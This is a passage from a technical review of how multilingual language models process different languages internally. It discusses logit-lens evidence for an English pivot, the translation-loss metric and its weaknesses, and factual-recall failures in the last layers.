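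*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours separate spaces. It applied the logit lens to Qwen-2.5-3B, using prompts about social concepts in English and Swahili, and found that the predictions for the two languages moved further apart with depth. But the model was small, and the lens reads out upcoming words, which should differ between English and Swahili in layers near the output.

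If Lim and colleagues are right, some of the accuracy gap between languages arises before the translation stage. The models they tested answered with a letter, so there was no word in the target language to get wrong. A model that doesn't connect a Yoruba question with what it learned from English text fails at solving the task. In Gemma 2 9B, the hidden states for most languages converged between layers 18 and 38, but those for Yoruba remained separate.

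### More balanced training data

LLaMA-2 is an extreme case because its training text was so heavily English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of similar size: Aya-23-8B, trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages; Llama-3.1-8B, trained mostly on English; and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a LLaMA-2 model further trained on a lot of Chinese text. The researchers gave the models word-translation tasks in 13 languages and, at each layer, added up the probabilities of the right word and its synonyms in every language.

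When translating from English into Chinese, Llama-3.1 showed mainly English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mainly Chinese from much earlier. Aya-23 showed several languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across all 54 translation tasks, the activity of eight of the 13 languages differed significantly between Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. The target language affected the middle layers more than the source language did.

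English was still the strongest language in Aya-23's middle layers. Trinley and colleagues suggest that the model draws on related languages, but Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and the researchers acknowledge that some overlap between the two languages' tokens probably remains. The source language in their main example is also English, so finding English in the middle layers is weak evidence that the model uses it as a pivot.

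*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving English out of the translation tasks but still checking the layers for it. English competed more strongly with the target language in LLaMA-2 than in Aya-23 or in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three models. This agrees with the low figure for Aya-23 in Schut and colleagues' study, and with the smaller English share that Bafna and colleagues found among Aya-23's correct middle-layer answers.

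In models with a strong English bias, the English phase can last through much of training. *OpenSeal* (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on the Chinese cloze task at successive checkpoints (copies saved during training). Both had a pronounced English phase around layer 24 throughout training, and Chinese took over in deeper layers. In the one trained only on texts paired with their translations, Chinese didn't overtake English until late in training.

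### Language information in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, show that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, retain information about which language the model is processing, even if languages share a space there. They took 400,000 sentences that exist in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and computed the centre of each language's sentences at every layer. In layer 8, halfway through the model, 98% to 99% of sentences lay closest to the centre of their own language.

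They also trained a simple classifier to recognize about 200 languages from the hidden states. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. The score was no lower at the middle layers than at the last one.

Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organizing the hidden states, although they do not rule out shared concepts. The first part of that conclusion goes further than the test allows, as a toy example shows. Suppose that each vector has one entry for the concept and one for the language:

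| Word | Concept entry | Language entry |
|---|---|---|
| cat (English) | 3 | 1 |
| *kat* (Dutch) | 3 | −1 |
| dog (English) | −3 | 1 |
| *hond* (Dutch) | −3 | −1 |

The English words average to (0, 1) and the Dutch words to (0, −1), because the concepts cancel out. Every word is closest to its own language's average, so a classifier that picks the nearest average would identify every word's language correctly. But "cat" and *kat* have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while "cat" and "dog" have one of −0.8. The concept affects a vector's position far more than the language does, and a later layer that uses only the first entry would receive the same value for "cat" and *kat*.

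Schut and colleagues found evidence that real models combine the two in a similar way. They wrote the hidden state for a question about the capital of Canada as a sum of two parts:

h(English question) = h_Ottawa + h_English

h(Dutch question) = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

If this is right, a weighted average of the two states should still contain the whole of h_Ottawa, and only the language part should change. When the researchers fed such mixtures through the remaining layers, accuracy stayed at about the level of the two original languages or between them, and the weights affected the language of the answer. All four models tended most strongly to answer in English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites similar evidence from activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another. In those experiments, researchers could change either the concept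 or the language without changing the other.

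## Measuring the failure: word translation across 108 language pairs

Bafna and colleagues used single-word translation to count how often each stage fails, because they needed only a list of words for "cat" in many languages to recognize the concept in any layer.

### 400 words in 36 languages

The researchers asked ChatGPT for 200 each of English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They removed names, culturally specific terms and anything missing from WordNet, a standard lexical database, then sampled 100 words of each kind. For each of these 400 words, they collected translations into 35 other languages from Google Translate, including synonyms and words for other senses, and did the same for synonyms in English. Any language in the lists can serve as source or target.

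The three source languages are Spanish, a high-resource language, Hindi, for which there is less text, and Telugu. Both models officially support Spanish and Hindi, but neither supports Telugu. The 36 target languages comprise the 25 that at least one model supports and 11 that neither does, including Marathi, Swahili, Nepali, Catalan and Yoruba. The three sources are also among the targets, so the 108 pairs apparently include each source paired with itself.

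The models were Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Aya-23 supports 24 of the 36 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and Llama-3.1 supports eight. Each prompt named the two languages, asked for a single word and gave the word to translate. The instruction was always in English. The researchers tried several wordings and kept one that worked well for both models.

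### Reading whole words from a middle layer

The logit lens gives one token at a time, but many words consist of several, so Bafna and colleagues applied it repeatedly. They first took the most probable first token at each layer. They then added the last layer's choice to the prompt, ran the model again, and took each layer's most probable second token, and so on. The "word" at layer 27 is the string of tokens that were most probable at that layer in each step.

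They did this for the last ten of each model's 32 layers, because correct answers began to appear at about that depth. Including earlier layers gave similar results.

Some of the decoded words were in neither the source nor the target language. When a model was translating the Spanish *piso* ("floor") into Uzbek, the sixth-to-last layer gave a Persian word. For *lento* ("slow"), again with Uzbek as the target, the third-to-last layer gave the Vietnamese *chậm*. Both counted as expressing the right concept.

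If a decoded word was on one of their word lists, the researchers took its language from the list. For other words, they used a language identification program and kept its label only if it named one of the 36 languages. In a sample checked by hand, 80% of the labels were right. Labeling errors affect the charts of which language appears at which layer, but not the count of failures.

### Translation loss

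For a source word x, Bafna and colleagues define translation loss as

TL(x) = max over all layers i < L of M′(O_i(x)) − M(O_L(x))

O_i(x) is the word decoded from layer i, and L is the last layer. M is 1 if the final answer is on the list for the target language and 0 otherwise. M′ is 1 if a word from an earlier layer is on the list for any language except the source language. Because the formula takes the maximum, one layer with such a word is enough.

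Adding up the loss for all words in the dataset D gives TL(D). Dividing that by d_F, the number of words with a wrong final answer, gives the translation loss proportion:

TLP = TL(D) / d_F

Suppose a model translates 100 words. It gets 30 right at the last layer, and for 75 of the words some earlier layer had a right answer. The translation loss is 75 − 30 = 45. There are 70 failures, so TLP is 45/70, or 64%. The other 25 failures count as failures of task solving, since no layer had a right answer. If I is intermediate accuracy and F is final accuracy, both in percent, then

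TLP = (I − F) / (100 − F)

This example assumes that the 30 words the model finally got right were all among the 75. A word that is right only at the last layer has a translation loss of −1, which cancels a real loss elsewhere. If two of the 30 were right only at the last layer, 47 failures would have had a right answer earlier, but the formula would still give 45. TLP can therefore be slightly too low, though such words seem uncommon.

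### The results

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, translation failure accounts for more than half of all failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. In the abstract of the version published in December, Bafna and colleagues write that the barrier explains "a dominant portion of error for a majority of language pairs".

The table gives the average TLP for each source language, with the standard deviation across target languages.

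| Source language | Aya-23, TLP | Llama-3.1, TLP |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% ± 7.3 | 68.0% ± 18.3 |
| Hindi | 59.6% ± 8.4 | 58.2% ± 15.3 |
| Telugu | 17.5% ± 4.0 | 52.1% ± 12.6 |
| Average | 49.6% | 59.4% |

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that final accuracy varies much more with the target language than intermediate accuracy does. When Llama-3.1 translated from Hindi, its intermediate accuracy averaged 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across targets. Its final accuracy averaged 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.8 points. So choosing, say, Nepali rather than German as the target had a modest effect on whether the right concept appeared in the middle layers, but a very large effect on whether the model produced the right word. If the model simply couldn't do the task when asked for Nepali, both accuracies should have dropped together.

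TLP was highest for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1, at 91.1%, and for Spanish to Catalan in Aya-23, at 82.3%. In the layer-by-layer charts, correct answers in other languages are common in the middle layers and disappear near the end, whether the target is Marathi or French. Correct target-language words replace them for French, but few do for Marathi.

Aya-23 supports three times as many of the target languages as Llama-3.1, but the two models were about equally accurate when the source was Spanish or Hindi. Llama-3.1 also handled Indonesian, which it doesn't officially support, much like a supported language. Bafna and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text matters here, rather than official support.

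### When the target language takes over

To locate the switch between stages, the researchers measured the share of correct answers that were in the target language at each layer. The share was low in the middle layers and rose steeply in about the last four. The largest single rise came no earlier than the fourth-to-last layer in Aya-23 and the third-to-last in Llama-3.1. The position of this rise did not correlate with final accuracy, so failures in low-resource languages probably don't come from switching a layer or two too late.

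Of the correct final answers, 92.6% in Aya-23 and 91.6% in Llama-3.1 had appeared in an earlier layer as a correct answer in a language other than the target. Bafna and colleagues take this as evidence that the model solves the task first and translates afterwards. The share was lower for well-supported target languages, where a model may more often produce the target word without translating.

The 92% figure means little unless we know how often the same thing happens when the final answer is wrong. TLP, which averages 49.6% and 59.4%, is a rough estimate of that rate. Words that end up right are therefore much more likely to have been right earlier, as we would expect from a two-stage process. But easy words would produce the same pattern. A model that has seen the word for "water" millions of times may have it right in both the middle layers and the final answer without one depending on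 the other. The paper does not compare the 92% figure with TLP, and testing whether the final answer depends on the middle layers would require intervening on them.

The researchers also counted which languages the right answers were in, across all decoded layers up to the fourth-last. English was the most common but made up less than half of the right answers in each model. The 15 most common languages covered 85% of them in Aya-23 and 97% in Llama-3.1. The mix of languages looked much the same regardless of the target language, and target-language words became more common only near the final layers. This is the main evidence for the claim that task solving is largely independent of the target language.

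The counts probably favour some languages over others for reasons unrelated to how the model works. A language with more accepted synonyms has more chances of a match, and the lists average 7.5 words per concept in English but only one in Chinese. Some words are also spelled the same in several languages, such as "animal" in English and Portuguese.

### English as a target, Telugu as a source

When the target is English, the correct English words appear early and stay until the last layer. The middle layers already lean towards English, so little is left to translate and TLP is low for these pairs. Whether the final answer is correct depends mostly on whether the model solved the task.

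Telugu as a source language gives a low TLP for the opposite reason. For most Telugu words, Aya-23 never reached a correct intermediate answer, so its errors on them were not translation failures. Its intermediate accuracy averaged only 25.3% with Telugu words, against 84.6% with Spanish and 76.1% with Hindi. Llama-3.1 did much better with Telugu.

Leaving out pairs with Telugu as the source or English as the target removes 38 of the 108 pairs. TLP is above 50% for all 70 remaining pairs in Aya-23 and for 90% of them in Llama-3.1. The headline figures depend on the choice of languages. Those 70 pairs are 65% of the total, which is exactly Aya-23's headline figure. With only Spanish and Hindi as sources, that figure would have been 97%. Adding a second source language that Aya-23 reads as badly as Telugu would have lowered it from 65% to about half.

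The Telugu results also show that TLP does not measure how reliable the translation stage is. When Aya-23 translated from Telugu into Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, task solving failed for 74% of the words, and the translation stage failed to express nearly all of the remaining right answers in Cebuano. Yet TLP for such a pair cannot be much above 26%. The table compares a simplified version of this case with two invented ones.

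| Case | Right at some earlier layer | Right at the end | TLP | Share of earlier right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example of 100 words above | 75 | 30 | 64% | 60% |
| Poorly understood source, no successful translations | 26 | 0 | 26% | 100% |
| Well-supported source and target | 95 | 85 | 67% | 11% |

The last case has the highest TLP because most of its few failures are translation failures, even though the model loses only one right answer in nine. The last column shows how well a model puts concepts into Marathi. Deciding which stage to repair first requires both TLP and the total number of failures.

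The test itself may cause some of the errors with Telugu. The dataset gives exactly one Telugu word per concept, and the one for "cliff" is క్లిఫ్, the English word spelled in Telugu letters. When the model was translating it into Italian, the second-last layer produced "clic", which looks like a phonetic rendering of the letters. A model that knew the ordinary Telugu expression for a cliff could still fail on this item. It isn't clear how many of the 400 Telugu entries are transliterations like this.

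### How the target language affects task solving

Bafna and colleagues point out that their two stages are not fully separate. When Aya-23 translated from Spanish, its intermediate accuracy was 32.9 points lower with Amharic as the target than with English. When it translated from Hindi, its intermediate accuracy was 12 points lower with Japanese than with English, although the model supports both. Asking for an answer in Amharic therefore seems to make the model worse at finding the concept.

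If so, repairing the last layers would not close the whole gap. The researchers conclude that models would still do worse in low-resource languages even if they lost nothing in translation. They see this as a reason to consider an explicit translation pipeline. Bafna later studied this approach with Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026).

If the request for Amharic disturbs the middle layers so much that no correct answer appears there, the word counts as a task-solving failure, even though the model would have solved it for an English target. In this respect, TLP understates how many failures the target language causes.

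### A larger model

Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for four language pairs. Its intermediate accuracy was similar on average to the 8-billion-parameter model's. Its final accuracy was higher for all four pairs, so TLP was lower, though still high. They call these results preliminary and say that the barrier may persist in larger models.

TLP falls slowly when a model's final accuracy improves but its intermediate accuracy doesn't. If intermediate accuracy stays at 75% while final accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, translation failures drop by almost half, from 45 to 25 per 100 words, but TLP drops only from 64% to 50%. A large model can therefore have a high TLP even if its translation barrier is much smaller than a small model's.

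Intermediate accuracy did not rise with model size, which is a little surprising. The smaller model may already have scored close to the maximum possible, in which case the test was too easy to show any improvement in understanding. This is only a guess, since the comparison covers just four language pairs and two models from the same family.

### Many chances in the middle, one at the end

Bafna and colleagues do not discuss several consequences of the definitions and word lists. The most obvious is that the comparison between the middle layers and the last one is uneven. Intermediate accuracy includes a right word at any of about nine layers, in any of 35 languages, whereas the model has only one attempt in one language for final accuracy.

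If each of nine layers had an independent 15% chance of being right, at least one would be right for 77% of words (1 − 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.77). Real layers are far from independent, since each one only adds to what the previous layers produced, so the true effect must be much smaller. But a model whose leading candidate changes from layer to layer between "cat", "dog" and "animal" still gets full credit for having found the concept, as long as one layer is right. Choosing a single middle layer in advance, using a separate set of words, would make the comparison fairer.

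The length of the word lists is probably a bigger problem. These are the average numbers of accepted words per concept in some of the languages:

| Language | Accepted words |
|---|---|
| Russian, Romanian | 12.9 |
| German | 9.8 |
| Indonesian | 9.0 |
| English | 7.5 |
| Greek | 2.7 |
| Marathi | 2.3 |
| Swahili | 1.7 |
| Catalan, Yoruba | 1.4 |
| Nepali | 1.1 |
| Telugu, Amharic, Chinese | 1 |

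The 36 lists together contain about 209 words per concept, counting repeated spellings separately. With Spanish as the source language, about 200 of those words would count as correct in the middle layers. If the target language is Amharic, only one word counts as correct in the final output.

A good Amharic synonym that Google Translate did not supply thus counts as a wrong answer, and also as a translation failure if the middle layers had shown the right English word. Suppose the model in the 100-word example actually gave 45 acceptable final answers, but the list contained only 30 of them. The true TLP would be (75 − 45) / (100 − 45), or 55%, instead of 64%.

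The missing synonyms would raise TLP most in the languages with short lists, which are mainly the low-resource ones, and the hypothesis predicts the same pattern. Two results suggest that list length is part of the explanation. Spanish to Catalan has the highest TLP of any pair in Aya-23, even though Catalan is very similar to Spanish and has plenty of text on the web. Bafna and colleagues name Greek among the languages where final accuracy is low, even though Aya-23 officially supports it. Catalan and Greek both have much shorter lists than most well-supported languages. Indonesian, which did well in Llama-3.1 without official support, has a long list.

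To check the quality of their lists, the researchers had fluent speakers rate 100 entries each in Polish and Turkish from 1 to 4. Coverage of the different senses scored 3.9 in Polish and 3.4 in Turkish, and the plausibility of the words scored 3.8 and 3.7. But both languages have about ten accepted words per concept, so the ratings give no information about Amharic or Nepali. A stricter test would cut every list to a single word and count again, or have native speakers judge the final answers.

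Automatic scoring raises similar doubts in other work on translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, and found that the target language predicts translation quality better than the source language does. This agrees with the large effect of the target language on final accuracy. However, the paper warns that the result may be an artifact of BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text.

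I would be wrong to dismiss the whole effect on these grounds, though.

When the source was Spanish or Hindi, Aya-23's TLP was above 50% for every target except English, including Russian and Romanian, which have the longest lists. Short lists can exaggerate the difference between high-resource and low-resource targets, but they cannot be the only reason translation failures outnumber other failures.

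### Later tokens and mixed words

The method for decoding longer words adds an error in the other direction. After the first step, every layer receives the beginning of the model's final answer. Suppose the English word "cliff" consisted of the tokens "cl" and "iff", and the task was to translate it into Italian. At the first step, a middle layer might give "cl" while the last layer gives "scog", the beginning of *scogliera*. At the second step, the model is continuing from "scog", so the middle layer is unlikely to give "iff", and the lens would miss a concept that the model had found.

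This makes intermediate accuracy, and therefore TLP, too low. It also overrepresents languages whose words are often single tokens, such as English, among the task-solving languages.

In one of the paper's examples, two languages mix within a word. For a translation of "animal" from Hindi into Turkish, the fifth-last layer gave 동물lar, the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. The ending may come from the Turkish text the last layer had already produced. Bafna and colleagues list 동물lar as a correct answer in Korean, although it does not exactly match the Korean word.

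### Copied words

A word decoded from a middle layer does not count if it is in the source language, because the model could have copied it from the prompt. But a copied word still counts if it is also the correct word in another language. *Gato*, for example, means "cat" in both Spanish and Portuguese. If a model translating from Spanish to Marathi only repeated *gato* in a middle layer, the model would count as having found the concept in Portuguese. If it then failed to produce the Marathi word, that would count as a translation failure, even though there would be no evidence that the model had understood anything.

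Spanish shares many spellings with Portuguese, Catalan and Italian. Hindi shares its script and some vocabulary with Marathi and Nepali, while no other language in the dataset uses the Telugu script. Intermediate accuracy was highest for Spanish and lowest for Telugu, as one would expect if copied source words inflated it. Differences in how well the models read the three languages would produce the same order, and are surely the main reason for Aya-23's very low score in Telugu. Excluding words spelled like the source word would show how much copying contributes.

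A tendency against copying could also explain why some correct answers disappear. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examined how a 24-layer model learns to translate during training. In the model's upper layers, correct translations dropped in the ranking if they shared tokens with the source word, even when they were identical to it. The paper attributes this to the layers below, which together discourage copying.

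If the models that Bafna and colleagues tested behave in the same way, they lose some correct words because those words resemble the source word, not because the models are bad at writing the target language. The cause would then lie in earlier layers than the loss. TLP can't distinguish these cases because it records only that a correct answer was present and later disappeared. Reworking the final layers might not help when the loss comes from this resemblance.

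### A task that leaves little to solve

Word translation makes the first stage, solving the task, about as easy as it can be, because the 400 words are general concepts and the model only has to recognize each one. Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in producing the target word, so translation is expected to cause a large share of the failures. With a hard mathematics problem in Marathi, many more failures would come from the mathematics, and TLP would be lower even if the model wrote Marathi just as badly.

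The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that correct concepts get lost on the way to the target language than it is for any estimate of how many failures in general use happen this way. Bafna and colleagues say that the result may depend on the type and difficulty of the task, and that further training or worked examples in the prompt could change it. They also note that they tested only two main models, and no encoder-decoder models, which process the input in a separate network. Because all their instructions were in English, they cannot tell how the language of the instruction affects the middle layers.

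They tried the same decoding on a few whole sentences, without scoring them. In one, the model translated into Chinese a French speaker's remark that their three minutes had surely not started yet. The text decoded from layer 25 began with "my three minutes" in English, then mixed in Chinese and what looks like the Vietnamese for "not yet". By layer 29, everything was in Chinese except the word "minute", and the final translation was correct.

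A German example shows why sentences are harder to score than single words. The final translation had the right words, but the verb was in the wrong place after *zuerst* ("first"). The layer 29 output had a verb directly after *zuerst*, as German requires, but was otherwise a jumble of German and English. Neither version is simply right or wrong, so the formula for translation loss would need a graded score for both content and wording.

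## Factual questions: right in English, wrong in the final answer

To answer a question about the capital of Canada, a model has to retrieve a fact that it may have learned mostly from English text. With factual questions, a model therefore has more chances to fail before the translation stage than with the single words that Bafna and colleagues used. Two studies from 2025 looked for factual questions where the model found the right answer but failed to give it in the target language, and each tried a repair based on what it found. These repairs are a rough test of whether the last layers cause the errors, because if they do, bypassing or correcting those layers should restore the right answers.

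Both studies used small open models, but larger and newer ones have a similar problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled free-form answers from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that their factual content varied with the language of the question.

### The KLAR questions

Wang and colleagues, who found the Canada example, built a dataset called KLAR, with 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They took the facts from an older collection, BMLAMA17, where the answer was often in the middle of a sentence. The answer has to come last for a model that writes from left to right, so they rewrote every question to end with "The answer is:". They also dropped relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another. The remaining 20 relations include capitals, official languages, and the instruments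 that musicians play.

The researchers scored the model's whole answer because a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. For example, when asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), which starts with the same token.

The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model with more balanced training data, in seven. LLaMA-2 answered 71.47% of the questions correctly on average, with 81.41% in English and 53.88% in Chinese. BLOOM averaged 43.24%.

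### Where the wrong answer overtakes

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers, both in the target language and in English. The token with the highest score has rank 0.

When LLaMA-2 answered correctly, the ranks of the English and target-language answers both improved sharply from about layer 12. From layer 28 of 32, the English answer's rank worsened, while the target-language answer's rank kept improving until the model produced that answer. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the ranks began to improve at layer 15 and diverged at layer 19.

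The researchers also compared hidden states at the end of the prompt across languages. For example, they compared a question about the capital of Canada in one language with three questions in another: a translation of it and two baselines, one about the capital of Spain and one about the official language of Spain. In LLaMA-2, similarity to the official-language question dropped at around layer 9, which suggests that the model had begun to process the relation, or the kind of fact it needed. Similarity to the other capital question dropped from layer 12, as the states began to reflect the particular answer. Similarity to the translated question stayed high until layer 28. These results are the evidence for the scheme in which a model identifies the relation, retrieves the object and then switches language.

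The analysis of failures covered facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. The right answer's ranks improved in the middle layers much as before, both in English and in the target language, but in the last layers a wrong answer in the target language ranked above it. The pattern is clearest in individual LLaMA-2 examples. When the model was asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, in Korean for that of Texas and in Ukrainian for that of Guyana, the right English answer ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers, but a wrong answer in the target language later replaced it.

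Part of this pattern was inevitable, because a wrong final answer must overtake the right one at some layer, and target-language words rank high only in the last layers even when the model is right. The informative finding is that the right English answer already ranked high by then.

The curves don't show the wrong answer's rank in English, which would help locate the error. If "Toronto" ranked just below "Ottawa" in the middle layers, the model's retrieval was already unreliable, and a small disturbance later would have been enough to change the answer. If "Toronto" ranked far lower, the last layers are more clearly responsible.

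Wang and colleagues don't report how many failures follow the pattern in their examples. Readers can't work this out from their averages, because the right answer's average rank can improve a lot without that answer reaching the top in most cases. They also tested only facts that the model knew in English, which excluded many failures of knowledge. Their study can show that the model loses answers late in its processing, but not what share of all errors this explains.

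Some evidence also suggests that models don't simply find an answer in English and then translate it. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used activation patching in ten languages to trace when information reaches the last token of the prompt. In models that write from left to right, information about the relation arrived first, then information about the language, and then the model extracted the answer. The paper concludes that extraction is language-specific. If so, a model asked in Chinese may retrieve the wrong city partly because the extraction itself is specific to Chinese, without any failure in a separate translation step.

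### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers introduce the errors, skipping them might help, but the model would still need a way to put the answer into the target language. Wang and colleagues replaced those layers with a linear function, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

Let F stand for everything the model does between layer n and the last layer, N, so that h_N = F(h_n). Near a known state h*, the function is roughly a straight line:

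F(h) ≈ F(h*) + J (h − h*) = J h + [F(h*) − J h*]

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. For example, suppose the input is a single number, F(h) = h², and h* = 3. The slope at h* is 6, so the approximation is 6h − 9. It is close at h = 3.1, where it gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but less accurate at h = 4, where it gives 15 instead of 16.

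The researchers computed J and the bracketed term for questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 per relation, and averaged them to get a matrix W_r and a vector b. They made one such function for each language:

f(h_n) = β W_r h_n + b

The factor β corrects for this approximation's known tendency to underestimate how far the vector moves. The function imitates what the last layers do on average when they succeed. It starts from layer 30 in LLaMA-2, where it replaces two layers, and from layer 21 in BLOOM, where it replaces three.

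Accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in LLaMA-2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. It improved in every language and for every relation. The overlap between the facts a model got right in different languages also rose, from 70.44% to 75.52% in LLaMA-2.

This only partly supports the diagnosis. After subtracting any new errors it introduced, the shortcut removed about 16% of LLaMA-2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. Either the remaining errors arose earlier or the linear function couldn't correct them. Since LLaMA-2 begins to change language at layer 28, a shortcut from layer 30 also skips only part of the change.

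English is a useful control because LLaMA-2 has nothing to translate. The shortcut still raised its English accuracy by 3.65 points, compared with an average of 4.69 in the other 11 languages. Chinese and Japanese gained about 7.5 points each, so languages far from English may get an extra benefit. In BLOOM, English gained 11.43 points, more than any other language. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than better translation.

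One possible explanation is that the vector b pushes the model towards the right type of answer. Because b is an average over correct answers, it may favour answers that are common in the dataset. BLOOM's accuracy on questions about continents, which have only a handful of possible answers, rose from 18.73% to 55.73%, while no other relation gained more than 17 points.

The tuning may also have inflated the gains. Wang and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 5 for each language and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. They do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. The best value for LLaMA-2 was 1.00 in Vietnamese and 4.75 in Catalan. They then tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the questions they had used to build it. The model already answered those questions correctly without the shortcut, so they could not add to the gains.

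### Translating the early answer from outside

A more direct way to recover a lost answer is to read the English word from an earlier layer and translate it with other software. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues took the lens's top tokens at the layer where the shortcut begins and put them through Google Translate. The results were correct only 13.93% of the time for LLaMA-2 and 15.68% for BLOOM, far below the models' unaided accuracy.

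The table shows some of LLaMA-2's scores. The last column is for an explicit translation pipeline that used Google Translate in both directions.

| Language | Unchanged model | Shortcut | Early answer, translated | Question and answer translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.41 | 85.06 | 43.05 | 81.41 |
| Spanish | 78.44 | 81.16 | 28.42 | 47.77 |
| Hungarian | 75.69 | 79.04 | 6.91 | 64.60 |
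| Japanese | 63.05 | 70.45 | 0.13 | 59.59 |
| Chinese | 53.88 | 61.40 | 1.67 | 60.38 |

These low scores count against the theory that the middle layers contain the right English word, but the English row suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the method. English questions need no translation, yet the early answer is right for only 43.05% of them, about half of what the same model gets right two layers later. Because the method misses about half the answers in English, we can't use it to measure how many are present in Japanese.

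Wang and colleagues blame the unreliability of translating single tokens. A name that takes several tokens comes out as a fragment, which Google Translate handles poorly. The choice of layer is probably also a problem. In their curves, the English answer has already been losing rank for two layers by layer 30, while the target-language answer may not yet be complete. Reading the answer at around layer 25 would test the idea more fairly.

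The lens itself may be at fault too, since its readings can be poorly calibrated, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out.

Translation adds its own errors. The explicit pipeline used complete English answers but still scored only 47.77% in Spanish, compared with 78.44% for the unchanged model. Names are hard to translate without context, and a valid alternative name may not match the expected answer.

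The shortcut starts from the same layer 30 vector as the early answer and does far better, so the vector contains much more information about the answer than its top token shows. But this doesn't establish that the vector contains the answer as an English word, since the answer could be there as a concept or already be largely in the target language. To support the claim that it is an English word, researchers would need to decode whole words before the handover and count how often the right English answer ranks first.

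### Sorting errors by the English answer

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made such a count in *Paths Not Taken*, although for single tokens. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta, on 477 facts from ten relations, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is", with no solved examples. The model completed only 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly.

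For the correct completions, the lens again showed the English answer rising in rank from around layer 10 and reaching first place, on average, at layer 21. The target-language answer replaced it in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues therefore used layer 21 to sort the 1,877 errors. The correct English answer ranked first at that layer in 407 of them (21.7%). They interpret the other 78.3% as cases where the model never retrieved the fact.

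Their tables give the same count for later layers, from which one can work out how much the choice of layer matters:

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Errors with the right English answer on top |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 21 | 22% |
| 22 | 25% |
| 23 | 24% |
| 24 | 23% |
| 25 | 25% |
| 26 | 51% |
| 27 | 43% |

The share is fairly stable from layer 21 to layer 25, then doubles. Some of the late rise may be real, if the model recalls the fact late or answers in English. But the scoring is loose. A token counts as right if it is any part of the right English answer, so a fragment of a few letters can match by chance. Fragments may be common near the output, where the model is starting to spell a word in another language.

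A missing token also doesn't prove that the answer was "never retrieved." The right English answer could have ranked second at layer 21, or the model could have reached the fact without using English. In 123 of the 508 correct completions, the top-ranked token at that layer was not a right English answer.

Even so, most of these errors probably begin before the translation stage. The model completed only 61.29% of the prompts correctly in English, its best language, so it failed on many of the facts even there. Wang and colleagues left such facts out of their error analysis, which is partly why late failure seems more prominent in their study. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that learning depends mainly on how often a fact appears in the training text. It also found that transfer between languages is limited and occurs mostly for relations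 that involve names.

### The translation skill the model didn't use

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the model loses English answers it has found because it lacks the vocabulary in the target language. They gave it the correct English answers and asked it to translate them, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". It got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when it also had to recall the fact.

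That comparison overstates the loss, because a recall prompt can fail before there is anything to translate. The conversion rate, the share of right English answers at layer 21 that end as right answers in the target language, is a closer match for the 56.1%. Over all non-English prompts, it was 48.6% (385 of 792). The facts a model recalls may also have answers that are easier to translate than the rest, so we can't tell from these two figures how much translation skill goes unused.

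The researchers then compared how the model handles the two tasks internally. They used activation patching, which needs a working run and one with a corrupted input. They copied one component's state from the working run into the corrupted one and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_working − P_corrupted)

If the right answer has a probability of 60% in the working run, 10% in the corrupted run and 15% after the repair, the repair restores 5 of the 50 percentage points lost, an effect of 10%. In layers 22 to 25, feed-forward steps had an average effect of 9.82%, compared with 2.74% for attention components. Feed-forward steps in the late layers mattered most in both tasks.

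However, the activity of the neurons inside those steps differed between recall and explicit translation, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 across layers 22 to 27. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model has a better translation pathway that it doesn't fully use during recall. But a cosine of 0.5 is hard to judge without a baseline, and only an intervention can show whether the difference between the tasks causes errors.

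### The translation difference vector

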